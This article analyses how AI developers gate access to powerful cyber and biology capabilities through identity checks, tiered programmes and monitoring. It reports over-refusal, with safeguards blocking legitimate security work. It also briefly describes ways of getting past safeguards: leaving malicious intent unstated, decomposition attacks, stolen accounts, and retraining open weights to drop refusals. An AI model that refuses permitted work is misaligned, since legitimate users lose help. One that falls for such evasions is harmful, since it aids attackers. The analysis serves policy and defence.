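# Identity verification and legitimate use in access to powerful AI

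## How access to powerful AI is restricted

Developers and governments restrict access to powerful AI by deciding who may use the most capable systems and which abilities each user gets. Since early 2026, the large developers have run trusted access programmes, which give approved users capabilities that ordinary users do not get, or fewer refusals. Approval often depends on proof of the applicant's identity, employer or country. These programmes are most developed in cybersecurity and biology. In all of them, the provider can verify these facts and still not know what the applicant intends to do.

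An engineer who maintains the Firefox web browser might ask an AI model to find exploitable flaws in it and to write an exploit for each one, which is code that shows the flaw can be used in an attack. The engineer would want to fix the flaws before anybody else finds them, but a criminal could send the same request, word for word, in order to break into Firefox users' computers. In November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop, OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. This work was defensive because the flaws were then reported to the software's owners and patched, whereas an attacker would have kept the same findings secret.

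Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes all of cybersecurity as dual-use, meaning that the same abilities can serve protective or harmful ends. The company's own rules show how little the text of a request reveals about whether it is legitimate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's generally available models may search for vulnerabilities in source code that the user owns. But pasting in a file does not prove ownership, and anyone can copy the code of an open-source program such as Firefox. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for its access scheme, even approved users may not send requests with stated malicious intent, but an attacker can get around this rule by leaving the intent unstated.

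This leads to two kinds of error. Over-refusal happens when an AI system turns away a person whose use is legitimate, and under-refusal happens when it helps a person who goes on to do harm. Stricter safeguards reduce under-refusal but increase over-refusal, and looser ones do the reverse. When requests are identical, however, a filter that sees only the text must treat them all alike. Suppose a hundred people send the Firefox request word for word, and 99 are defenders and one is an attacker. The filter can either refuse 99 defenders to stop the attacker or help all hundred. Training the filter better does not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the attacker from the defenders. Which error is worse depends on how much damage the attacker can do and whether he could get the same help elsewhere.

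Anthropic has leaned towards over-refusal in the models it offers the general public. It says that these models block most cyber work, and that it is still trying to reduce false positives in ordinary secure coding. In April 2026 Tim Becker, who was using Anthropic's model Claude to develop exploits, complained on X that he got the same error each time he tried to resume a session. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported similar complaints from others in the field, who said that an earlier message could trigger a block on a harmless follow-up, forcing them to restart the session. These few accounts do not show how often legitimate requests are blocked.

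Safeguards can block less when a provider has information about who is sending a request, and Anthropic has measured the difference. Help Net Security describes a test in which the company ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges in planning and carrying out multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Under the safeguards for ordinary users, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt. Under those for Defense Access, a tier for protective work, 46 attempts were blocked at some point and four succeeded. Under those for Red Team Access, a tier for people who simulate attacks with permission, no attempts were blocked and the model completed 34. Only the assumed status of the account varied. Because the tasks resemble attacks, the test doesn't show how often the Defense Access safeguards block legitimate protective work. The results also come from the company's test of its own safeguards.

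### Hosted models and released weights

A provider can tell accounts apart in this way only while the model runs on computers that the provider controls or can supervise. In hosted access, the user sends text over the internet to such a computer and gets text back. The provider can record each request, screen it with a second program called a classifier, tighten the safeguards quickly or close the account. A developer can instead release the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see requests, and can retrain it until it stops refusing them. The developer cannot recall the weights once they have been downloaded.

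Hosted access can also be withdrawn from everyone at once. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that in June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend two publicly released models. If people had downloaded the models' weights, the order could not have removed those copies. Even with a hosted model, revocation prevents only future use, and users keep any exploits the model has already written for them.

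Released weights also weaken the case for restricting hosted models. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on OpenAI's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This complaint is strongest when open models are nearly as good as the restricted ones at the task, because restriction then mostly slows the defenders. If the open models are much worse, restriction still denies attackers capabilities they could not get otherwise.

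### The steps of an access gate

An access gate is the sequence of checks a user must pass before using a restricted capability. The first is identity verification, which checks who is behind the account. Anthropic asks individuals for a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for a legal name, address and business registration number.

Authentication checks at every login that the person logging in is the approved holder of the account. Anyone who steals an approved account gains its access, so OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber programme to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey. This credential is tied to a physical device, so a thief cannot obtain it by tricking the owner into typing a password. Members without a passkey revert to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber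 access*. Software that calls a model without a human logging in usually presents an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Anthropic allows its Defense users only API keys that expire within seven days, and allows none from 15 December 2026.

The next step is authorisation, in which the provider decides what the person may do. It can refuse someone even when their identity is not in doubt. OpenAI warns individual applicants that completing the security setup and identity check does not guarantee approval. It also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the security of others. In October 2026, an earlier version of Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* listed the nature of an organisation's work, its legal environment and the customers it ultimately serves as possible grounds for refusal. Authorisation can also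 vary by model. An account in OpenAI's lower tier meets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards still apply to it on Astra.

In security testing, authorisation also means permission from a system's owner to test it. An AI provider's approval cannot supply that permission, so OpenAI restricts approved users to systems that they own, operate or have explicit authority to test.

Monitoring is the only step that provides evidence of what an account holder actually does, and it does so only after access has begun. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default it wants human reviewers to be able to check what its automated systems flag. For a time, it did not offer the programme to most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that provides access to Claude, because Bedrock did not yet support such review. However, organisations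 that already have an exemption from data retention for certain models can keep it in the programme, so Anthropic can see less of how they use those models. Google leaves some of the monitoring to the organisations being monitored. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, participating organisations must track their own employees' access and use.

The last step is revocation, when the provider decides whether access should continue. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Effective revocation depends on earlier monitoring, since a provider with few records has little to act on.

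### How the current schemes developed

The governance researcher Toby Shevlane described this idea in 2022, before the programmes existed, and called it structured access. A developer lets others use a model at arm's length instead of distributing it, and limits both what they can do with it and their ability to modify it.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify their identity before using its newest models. The market research firm Forrester inferred several motives in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, including shutting out malicious developers, protecting the models from intellectual property theft and connecting a dangerous prompt to a real person. The concern with theft is as much commercial as protective.

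In February 2026 OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, with automated identity verification. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to its Mythos model for defensive work. A week later OpenAI said it was extending its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI also added further tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders, and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to be more permissive with security work. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards."

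In July, Google reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners. It published no selection criteria, as TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out, so outsiders could not tell what would count as trusted. On 2 September, Google launched the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reported more than 650 partners and said that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms would come first.

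*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google went further at the end of that month, offering Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, at first only to selected defenders in Fairwind. Argon is a general model, and Google claims it excels at legal and financial work as well as cyber defence, according to Arab News. People who wanted it for contracts or accounts therefore had to wait, partly because others might misuse its ability to find software flaws.

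OpenAI and Anthropic meanwhile reorganised their schemes into tiers. In August OpenAI added two levels, Blue and Red, and another specialised model to its security project Daybreak, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak Access. On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and its Cyber Verification Program into one programme with three tiers. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's consent, and red teaming means simulating a whole attack, also with consent. In late 2026 the three companies offered the following:

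| Scheme | Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Access | Blue | Vulnerability triage, code review, malware analysis, incident response | Individuals and organisations |
| | Red | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit validation and development | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | Individuals and organisations |
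| | Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| | Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each, after a review in collaboration with the US government |
| Google, Fairwind Program | No named tiers | Finding and patching vulnerabilities, authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering, malware analysis | Organisations, after background checks |

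OpenAI and Anthropic distinguish defence from offence slightly differently. OpenAI puts exploit validation, which means confirming that a suspected flaw can be exploited, in its upper tier. Anthropic puts vulnerability validation in its lowest tier and lists blocked exploit validation as a reason to apply to its programme. A defender who needs to know whether a flaw is real might therefore count as a high-risk applicant at OpenAI and an ordinary one at Anthropic.

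Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts applications from individuals for its upper tiers, so independent researchers cannot apply on their own, even with strong proof of identity.

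## Identity, legitimate purpose and public interest: three separate questions

Who the user is, whether the use is legitimate and whether it serves the public are separate questions, and a provider needs different evidence to answer each.

### The terms

The word "legitimate" can describe a person, an activity or an institution, so this section defines its terms first. Each case in the table meets the condition in its own row but fails the one in the next.

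| Condition | Meaning | A case that meets it and fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The provider has checked that the account belongs to a particular person or organisation | A man with a conviction for extorting companies over stolen data applies under his real name. His passport is genuine, but his record is a good reason to refuse him |
| Legitimate user | The provider judges that the person has an acceptable reason, role or record for holding access | A respected security engineer uses her access to write an exploit, then sells it to an extortion gang |
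| Lawful use | The activity breaks no law | An engineer with access for defensive work only writes an exploit for his own company's product in a closed laboratory. He breaks no law but exceeds what the provider approved |
| Authorised use | The provider has approved this kind of activity, and the owner of any system involved has agreed to it | An approved tester breaks into a company's mail server at the company's request and copies employees' private medical messages as proof. The provider and the company agreed to the test, but the employees did not |
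| Legitimate use | The activity is lawful, stays within the terms of access and has the permission of the people it affects, where it needs their permission | A stamp collector has a model repair the database of his own collection, which nobody else uses |
| Public interest | The activity benefits people beyond the user and the provider | |

Legitimate use includes lawful and authorised use. Beyond that, a use can meet one of the three conditions of verified identity, legitimate purpose and public interest without meeting another. Someone who gives no name can use a model legitimately. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network without permission, finds a flaw and reports it may benefit the patients, even though the break-in was illegitimate.

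The legitimacy of a use is also separate from the legitimacy of the body that grants access, which depends on whether that body has rightful authority to decide. Someone can doubt that a private company should control who gets a powerful model and still agree that a programmer who uses the model to repair her own software is doing nothing wrong. An elected government acting within its powers may also approve a use that harms people who never agreed to it. According to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*, OpenAI wants to avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access to legitimate defensive tools, and relies on strong identity checks to determine who reaches the more advanced capabilities. Fixed criteria like these can make the company's decisions less arbitrary, but they do not make the approved users' activities legitimate, and OpenAI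 still has to use judgement when it considers an applicant's intended use.

### Why knowing the user does not settle the use

The argument for keeping identity and legitimacy apart has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An identity check shows that an account belongs to N, a particular person or organisation.
2. Whether a use is legitimate depends on what N does, to whom and with whose permission.
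3. N can use the same account legitimately or illegitimately.
4. Therefore, knowing that the account belongs to N does not settle whether a particular use is legitimate.

Suppose a user asks a model for a Firefox exploit on Monday and reports the flaw to the browser's developers. On Tuesday, the same user asks for an exploit for another flaw and sells it to a criminal. The provider has the same identity file on both days, so the file cannot distinguish the legitimate use from the illegitimate one.

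Premise 3 is the most open to challenge. It would be false if the provider limited the account so tightly that N could do nothing harmful with it. But then the limits would protect other people no matter who held the account.

The conclusion is also fairly modest, since identity can still be relevant and is sometimes necessary. When a system's owner permits a test, the permission goes to particular people. A provider that does not know who N is cannot check whether N is one of them.

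Privacy theory contains a similar argument. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, describes a setting's norms with three parameters: the actors (the information's subject, sender and recipient), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. When someone applies for a mortgage, for example, the actors are the applicant, the credit bureau and the bank. The information is a credit report, and the transmission principle is that the applicant has signed a waiver. Without the waiver, it would be inappropriate for the bureau to send the bank the same report. Nissenbaum holds that the three parameters are independent and that no single one can define people's expectations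 of privacy.

The theory concerns personal information, so applying it to AI access is an analogy. The actors would be the user, the provider and the owner of the software. The information would be the details of a flaw, and the transmission principle might be that the user tells only the owner until a patch is ready. An identity check identifies one of the actors but gives the provider no information about the transmission principle, which differs between N's Monday and Tuesday.

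Contextual integrity has wide support. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, calls it a dominant, perhaps the dominant, theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. It is harder to apply. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that research on language models often adopts the theory's terms while neglecting its core principles, and endorses the view that a social theory needs more than an algorithm. The warning also applies to access programmes, where a provider could record an actor, an information type and a condition for every request and still not know which combinations people in the field accept. Nissenbaum points out that explicit norms cover only a fraction of everyday information flows, and that new technology creates flows for which no norm existed.

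### Three objections

N's record is still evidence of N's purpose, since a person who has reported flaws to software owners for ten years will probably report the next one. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 people apply for access, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest are defenders. Half of the defenders have a long public record of reporting flaws, and so does one attacker in twenty. If the provider admits only people with such a record, it lets in 4,950 defenders and five attackers, and the share of attackers falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But it also turns away 4,950 defenders to keep out 95 attackers, and it cannot tell the five attackers it admitted from the defenders.

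So a record can justify treating one group of applicants differently from another, but it can't establish what any one applicant will do. A record is also separate from identity. A passport lets the provider look up N's record, but if N has no record, as might be true of a student, the passport adds very little.

Sellers of AI chips use similar evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks in which a seller asks whether a customer's declared use fits its actual business. If a weather-forecasting company says it wants chips for forecasting, its business makes the claim more credible, although the chips could be used for other work after delivery.

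Another objection is that accountability deters misuse. N is less likely to send a harmful request if N knows the provider can trace it to N's real name. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes a mechanism that combines verified accounts with logs of their requests. Regulators can then follow up on a particular deployment without the provider having to decide which ones are concerning. This helps providers that would rather not judge purposes.

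Deterrence works only on people who expect the authorities to trace and punish them. It has little effect on an attacker in a country that protects him, or on a thief using somebody else's account. It also depends on how long providers keep records. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs or have nothing retained. If an attack came to light 40 days after the request that helped the attacker, the record of that request might already be gone.

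A regulator who follows up on a suspicious request must decide whether the use was legitimate, which requires knowing what the user did, to whom and with whose permission. Accountability therefore postpones the question of legitimacy until after the use. This may be a reasonable trade-off for minor harms, because most users never face the question. But if the harm is serious and irreversible, even an accurate answer comes too late to protect the victims.

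The objection from licensed roles goes further, because a licence permits its holder to do something. A doctor may prescribe drugs that other people may not, so a pharmacist who knows that N is a doctor knows that N may prescribe them. Likewise, a government certificate for work with dangerous pathogens might seem to settle whether N may ask a model about them.

But a licence covers only a kind of activity under certain conditions, so the doctor's licence does not cover a prescription for a patient who does not exist. Ownership comes closest to establishing that a use is legitimate, since people who test their own computers need no one else's permission. Even then, checking N's identity is not enough, because the provider must also know that N owns the computer being tested. Owning one computer does not entitle N to use the same exploit on a neighbour's.

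All three objections are good reasons for a provider to check identity, but they don't refute premise 3, because people with good records, traceable accounts and valid licences can still misuse a model.

### Four test cases

The distinction should give clear answers in cases where identity and use point in different directions.

A security tester who has passed every check at a provider, works for a reputable firm and holds red-team access is a legitimate user by any ordinary standard. If she tests a hospital's patient portal without the hospital's permission, however, that use is illegitimate. It would also break OpenAI's rule against testing systems without authorization. This is true even if she means well, because the test might crash the portal while patients need it, and the hospital is entitled to decide whether and when to take that risk.

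A volunteer who publishes a small file-compression program under a pseudonym might ask a model to find errors that an attacker could exploit, so that she can repair them. The provider does not know who she is, but she has every right to change her own program, and the repairs will make its users safer. If the capability is dangerous, the provider may still have a reason to refuse her because it lacks the evidence to distinguish her request from an attacker's, but this does not make her use illegitimate. Proof that she controls the program's code would help the provider judge this request more than her passport would.

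A use can be legitimate without benefiting the public. Suppose a trading firm wants a model to make its software a few thousandths of a second faster than its rivals', so that it captures profits that would otherwise go to them. The firm is easy to identify, owns the software and breaks no rule, but the public gains nothing from its use of the model. Whether the firm should get access depends on whether the programme requires a public benefit, which an identity check cannot determine.

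A one-time check works least well when a researcher's project changes. Suppose a virologist gets access to an AI model to help design a diagnostic test. A year later, she starts to study which mutations would let the virus escape detection. This work can help improve the test, but it could also help someone spread the virus unnoticed. She would pass a second identity check because her name, employer and qualifications have not changed, but nobody has approved her new work.

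The data protection principle of purpose specification, which Nissenbaum quotes, allows an organisation to use personal data for a new purpose only if it is compatible with the original one and the organisation specifies it when the purpose changes. A similar rule for AI access would require the virologist to report her new project. The provider could allow a small change, such as a diagnostic test for a related virus, without a new review, and review the work on escape mutations afresh.

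### Wybitul's case for verified credentials

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, makes a much stronger claim for verification. His example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. It might come from someone developing a vaccine or from someone who wants to modify a virus to evade the immune system. He argues that the harm depends on who is asking and why, and that an attacker can fake both in the text of a request. He therefore proposes that providers obtain context that is harder to fake, from identity checks, institutional affiliations or government certificates.

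His system would refuse ambiguous requests by default. The provider would first work with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories, and choose a check for each category. When the model starts to produce an answer, a classifier would determine which category it falls in, and the system would look up whether the user has passed the corresponding check. If the classifier were unsure, the system could log more and review the answer before releasing it. Wybitul illustrates the scheme with three levels in pathogen biology:

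| Risk level | Example of content | Required check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a method of editing genes | Identity verification |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

The default refusal is meant to stop decomposition attacks, in which an attacker splits a question the model would refuse into several ordinary ones it would answer. Under Wybitul's scheme, clever wording would not be enough without credentials. He also argues that if the provider demands verification only for requests it already refuses, legitimate users lose nothing and gain a way to get an answer.

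To estimate the inconvenience, Wybitul considered a system so poorly tuned that it required verification for every query about pathogens. He searched the topic labels of a million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai for words such as "virus", "bacteria" and "immune". The matching topics made up 0.85% of the conversations. He treats this as an upper bound on the inconvenience, since a real system would require verification for fewer queries, and compares it with an existing safety filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries.

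The estimate can help a provider predict how many of its customers would complain. But because it counts topic labels, it misses pathogen questions in conversations labelled as something else, and it leaves out businesses that reach the model through an API. It also averages over all users, most of whom would never notice the system, although a microbiologist might encounter it every day. With a similar search, Wybitul found that all of biology made up 2.98% of conversations, so the topics he counted as pathogen-related were equivalent to more than a quarter of biological use.

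Wybitul's scheme starts from two unknowns, who is asking and why, but his description of the credentials suggests that they verify only the first. He writes that identity checks would serve mainly to maintain an audit trail and deter misuse. Biosafety certificates would show that users can handle sensitive information and materials responsibly, but someone with that ability can still have a harmful purpose. A certified virologist who planned to make a virus more dangerous would get the answer about surface proteins, while an uncertified student who wanted to understand a vaccine would not.

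It could still reduce both kinds of error if few certified people are malicious and many attackers cannot get a certificate. Like a good record, it would then sort people by how likely they are to misuse the answer, which falls short of the solution Wybitul promises in his title. He also acknowledges that requiring certificates in countries that lack them could shut out legitimate researchers, and suggests approving those researchers manually.

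*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, draws the categories more narrowly. It uses 542 test prompts to measure which biological questions AI models refuse. The paper proposes that models always answer 144 of them, which cover harmless biology and general or widely known facts about risky subjects. Another 149 cover research with notable potential for misuse, and models would answer these for verified researchers. The remaining 249 concern the most dangerous subjects, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, where a mistake about a user's purpose could cause a catastrophe. Being a verified researcher would not be enough to get answers to these, and specialists who need to test a model's remaining dangerous abilities would face further vetting.

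### Access control by purpose

Computer scientists have tried to include purpose in access rules. In the early 2000s, they looked for ways to make databases enforce the privacy promises companies made to their customers. Byun and Li observe in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* that traditional access control deals with which user performs which action on which data, while a privacy policy deals with which data is used for which purpose. For example, a promise to use an address only for billing does not specify which employees may read it.

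Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, define a purpose as the reason for collecting or accessing data. They arrange purposes in a tree that runs from general to specific, so that marketing might sit above marketing by third parties. Each item of data carries its intended purposes, which consist of a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited purposes, P. Each request carries an access purpose. The system grants the request if both of these conditions hold:

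- The access purpose is in A, or lies below a member of A in the tree.
- The access purpose is not in P, and lies neither above nor below any member of P.

Prohibitions override permissions. Suppose a company allows a customer's address to be used for all general purposes but prohibits its use for third-party marketing. An employee who requests the address for administration will get it, but one who requests it for "marketing" will not, because marketing includes third-party marketing.

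An AI provider could use the same logic. If it allowed security testing but prohibited tests without the owner's permission, its system would reject an application for "security testing" as too broad. The applicant would have to name a narrower purpose, such as testing a client's payment system under a signed contract.

The rule is exact, but the system still has to determine the purpose of each access. Byun and Li consider three methods. Users can state their purpose, which is simple but "requires complete trust on the users". The organisation can register a purpose for each piece of software, which works when the software can do only one thing and fails when it serves several. Or the system can infer the purpose from the circumstances. If an employee in the shipping department looks up an address during office hours with a particular program, the purpose is probably shipping, though Byun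 and Li warn that such inferences may be hard to make accurately and efficiently. Registering a purpose for each piece of software works badly for a general-purpose AI model, since people use it for almost everything.

Byun and Li have users state their purpose and check that the user's role permits it. In their example, members of an online marketing team may access data to send customers news about a service, but only if this is their assigned task and the time is between nine and five. An employee who meets those conditions can state the right purpose, copy the addresses and sell them. The system checked only that he was entitled to claim the purpose, not that he had it. Kabir, Wang and Bertino (2011), in *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles*, allow some purposes only under conditions, and verify them from attributes of the user and the context. So a purpose-based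 model still depends on facts about the person and the circumstances, because these are what a computer can observe.

Stating a purpose still has some value, because it gives the provider something to compare with later activity, and a user who departs from that purpose can no longer claim to have misunderstood. But this works only if somebody restricts which purposes are acceptable. Nissenbaum, drawing on the legal scholar Fred Cate, points out that a rule requiring companies to specify their purposes has a glaring loophole if they may specify any purpose they like. Access programmes partly close this loophole by naming acceptable kinds of work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, for example, warned applicants that reviewers might ask which defensive workflows they wanted to support. "Defensive" is still a broad category, and it is also unclear how far a provider can verify such a statement.

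### No harm or public benefit

A provider that knew every applicant's purpose for certain would still have to decide which purposes are good enough. Under a no-harm test, the provider grants access if it does not expect the use to wrong or endanger other people. Under a public-benefit test, the use must also help somebody besides the user and the provider. The trading firm passes only the no-harm test.

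OpenAI appears to require a legitimate purpose for access to some models for biology, and public benefit as well for others. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI offers its mainline models to vetted organisations for legitimate work in the life sciences, and asks about the organisation and its proposed uses. The conditions are stricter for GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for life sciences research. According to IT Brief UK, organisations must be conducting legitimate scientific research with public benefit, and must maintain controls against misuse. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI invites applications to a related scheme from teams working on projects "with clear public benefit."

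The wording of access criteria does not always separate legitimate purpose from public interest. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for GPT-Rosalind, lists "beneficial use" as a principle and explains it as a requirement that the organisation be engaged in legitimate scientific research. But legitimate research can fail to benefit the public, as when a company studies a compound only to work around a rival's patent and then drops it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen others' security, but this is one factor among several, so a firm with private aims might still be given access.

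There are good reasons to make the no-harm test the default. People do not normally have to show that a purchase will benefit strangers. Benefits are hard to predict, particularly in basic research, and reviewers are likely to favour familiar institutions with polished proposals. A public-benefit test also lets the provider decide which aims are worthwhile, and people disagree about that, especially when the user is a government. Requiring public benefit therefore needs a special justification, such as scarcity or risk to others.

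Scarcity justifies ranking applicants by public interest when giving access to one means denying it to another. If a provider has enough reviewers to approve only 50 teams this month, it makes sense to put a team that protects hospitals ahead of one that protects a trading advantage. Once there is room for everyone, scarcity is no longer a reason to refuse the trading firm. The provider should also be able to show that the shortage is real. If it could hire more reviewers cheaply, it would be using a shortage it had created to favour some applicants over others.

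The argument from risk applies even when there is plenty of capacity. Every approved account carries some risk to people who never agreed to it, because a thief may steal the account or the user may be dishonest. If the chance of this is one in 10,000 and the resulting harm would cost other people $100 million, each account imposes an expected cost of $10,000 on them. A vaccine project may bring them benefits worth many times that, whereas the trading firm offers them none. If the worst harm were only $100,000, the expected cost would be $10, and demanding a public benefit would be petty. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but they show why a provider might apply the no-harm test to code review and the public-benefit test to tools for attacking power grids.

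A public benefit does not make an account safer. A charity that stores its passwords carelessly is a greater danger than a trading firm that guards them well, so the stricter public-interest test has to apply in addition to security requirements. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes combining the two for hazardous biological data. Approved researchers would run their code on the data in a closed computing environment, and only outputs that passed a risk check could leave. The researchers and their institutions would sign agreements limiting them to public-interest projects and prohibiting malicious or unduly dangerous aims.

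Contextual integrity can give "public benefit" a narrower meaning. When a new technology changes how information moves, Nissenbaum would first examine the costs and benefits to the people affected. She would then ask whether their distribution is fair, along with other moral and political questions, and finally whether the change serves the purposes of the setting, which in healthcare include curing and preventing disease. A reviewer using this approach would judge a virology project by what it could do for medicine, without having to rank it against every other human aim. The trading firm could argue that faster trades serve the purposes of a market, but it would have to explain how saving a few thousandths of a second benefits anyone else.

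## What an identity check proves

How firmly an identity check links an account to a real person depends on the documents the provider accepts and on how it compares them with the applicant.

### The steps of a remote check

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines that federal agencies use when they enrol people in online services, and other organisations may adopt them. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, set out the current version. If an applicant wants to prove her identity from home with a driving licence, the check typically runs as follows:

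1. The provider, or a company it hires, collects the licence and enough details to single out one person, such as her name, date of birth, address and licence number.
2. Software or a trained agent examines the licence for security features that are hard to copy, such as holograms. If a document carries a digital signature, software can confirm that the issuing authority signed it.
3. The provider compares the details with a reliable outside record. A well-made card with an invented number should fail here.
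4. The applicant photographs or films her face, and software or an agent compares it with the portrait on the licence. Further tests look for signs that the camera is seeing a picture or an altered video instead of a living person.
5. The provider opens the account, notifies the applicant at an address it has confirmed, and binds a means of login to the account, such as a security key.

The last step matters because a correct check is of little use if somebody else can attach a key to the account afterwards. So when the applicant registers her key in a later session, NIST requires the provider to confirm that she is the same person, either with a code or by comparing her face again.

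A provider can also skip the face comparison. For some documents, NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* allow the provider to mail a code to a confirmed address instead, or to make a tiny payment to the applicant's bank account and ask her for the amount.

Know-your-customer checks usually include a search of sanctions lists, which are government lists of people and organisations that businesses may not deal with. The search doesn't test whether the applicant gave their real name, so it is reliable only if earlier steps have established that. A clear result means that the name isn't listed, which is true of almost everyone, including most people who are planning a crime.

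### What each NIST level claims

NIST defines three identity assurance levels (IALs), each building on the one below. It also grades identity evidence as Fair, Strong or Superior. Evidence from a bank or a mobile phone company is typically Fair. Strong evidence carries a portrait or other biometric, and its issuer is subject to public oversight. Superior evidence also carries a digital signature, and its issuer must have enrolled the holder under supervision.

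| Level | Evidence | Comparison with the applicant | Attacks NIST intends it to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One document of any grade, with some conditions on Fair ones | Remote or on site, face match optional | Automated mass enrolment, synthetic identities, use of leaked personal details |
| IAL2 | One Fair and one Strong document, two Strong ones, or one Superior one | Remote or on site, by face match, posted code or digital credential | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents and simple deception |
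| IAL3 | At least the IAL2 evidence, and a biometric sample | On site, with a trained agent | Also advanced forgery, theft and deception, and later denial by the person who enrolled |

The levels help in judging what AI providers ask for. Anthropic accepts an ordinary driving licence on its own, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. That would satisfy the evidence rule for IAL1 but not for IAL2, which needs a second document unless the first is Superior. A passport with a chip could be enough for IAL2 if software checks its digital signature. This is only a rough comparison, because Anthropic doesn't claim a level and its contractor may consult records that the company doesn't describe. But no check that an applicant completes at home can reach IAL3.

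Even IAL3, the highest level, establishes only who someone is. Temoshok and colleagues note that organisations may use the result when deciding whether a person is suitable for a service, but they place that decision outside the guidelines. A convicted extortionist who applies under his real name could therefore pass at every level, and a check at IAL3 would only make the provider more certain of his identity.

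### OpenAI's requirements for individuals

Individual applicants for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, who must be at least 18, need a paid plan, a physical security key and Advanced Account Security turned on before the identity check can begin. According to Biometric Update, a company called Persona conducts the check, which consists of a government ID check, KYC checks and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI's support staff do not disclose the checks behind a result, so a rejected applicant can't find out from them whether the problem was a blurred photograph or a match on a list.

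OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* help page explains that the setting turns off passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. Users need two secure ways to sign in and must save recovery keys. For Daybreak, one of the two has to be a certified physical key that never releases the secret stored on it. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not count. When a member registers a key, OpenAI also checks signed information from the key about its model, and it currently rejects two models made by TrustKey.

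The applicant completes the identity check from an account that a key already protects, which strengthens the link between person and account. If a member later turns the setting off or removes the last qualifying key, OpenAI can withdraw approval, and the member has to verify their identity again. This is sensible because someone else might have taken over the account while it was less secure.

OpenAI postponed the deadline for existing members twice. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (OpenAI, April 2026) gave it as 1 June, reports in July gave 1 September, and the later help page gives 1 October.

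Organisations can instead attest to OpenAI that their own login systems resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into entering their credentials on a fake website. This is easier for organisations, but it means OpenAI takes their word for something it tests directly for individuals.

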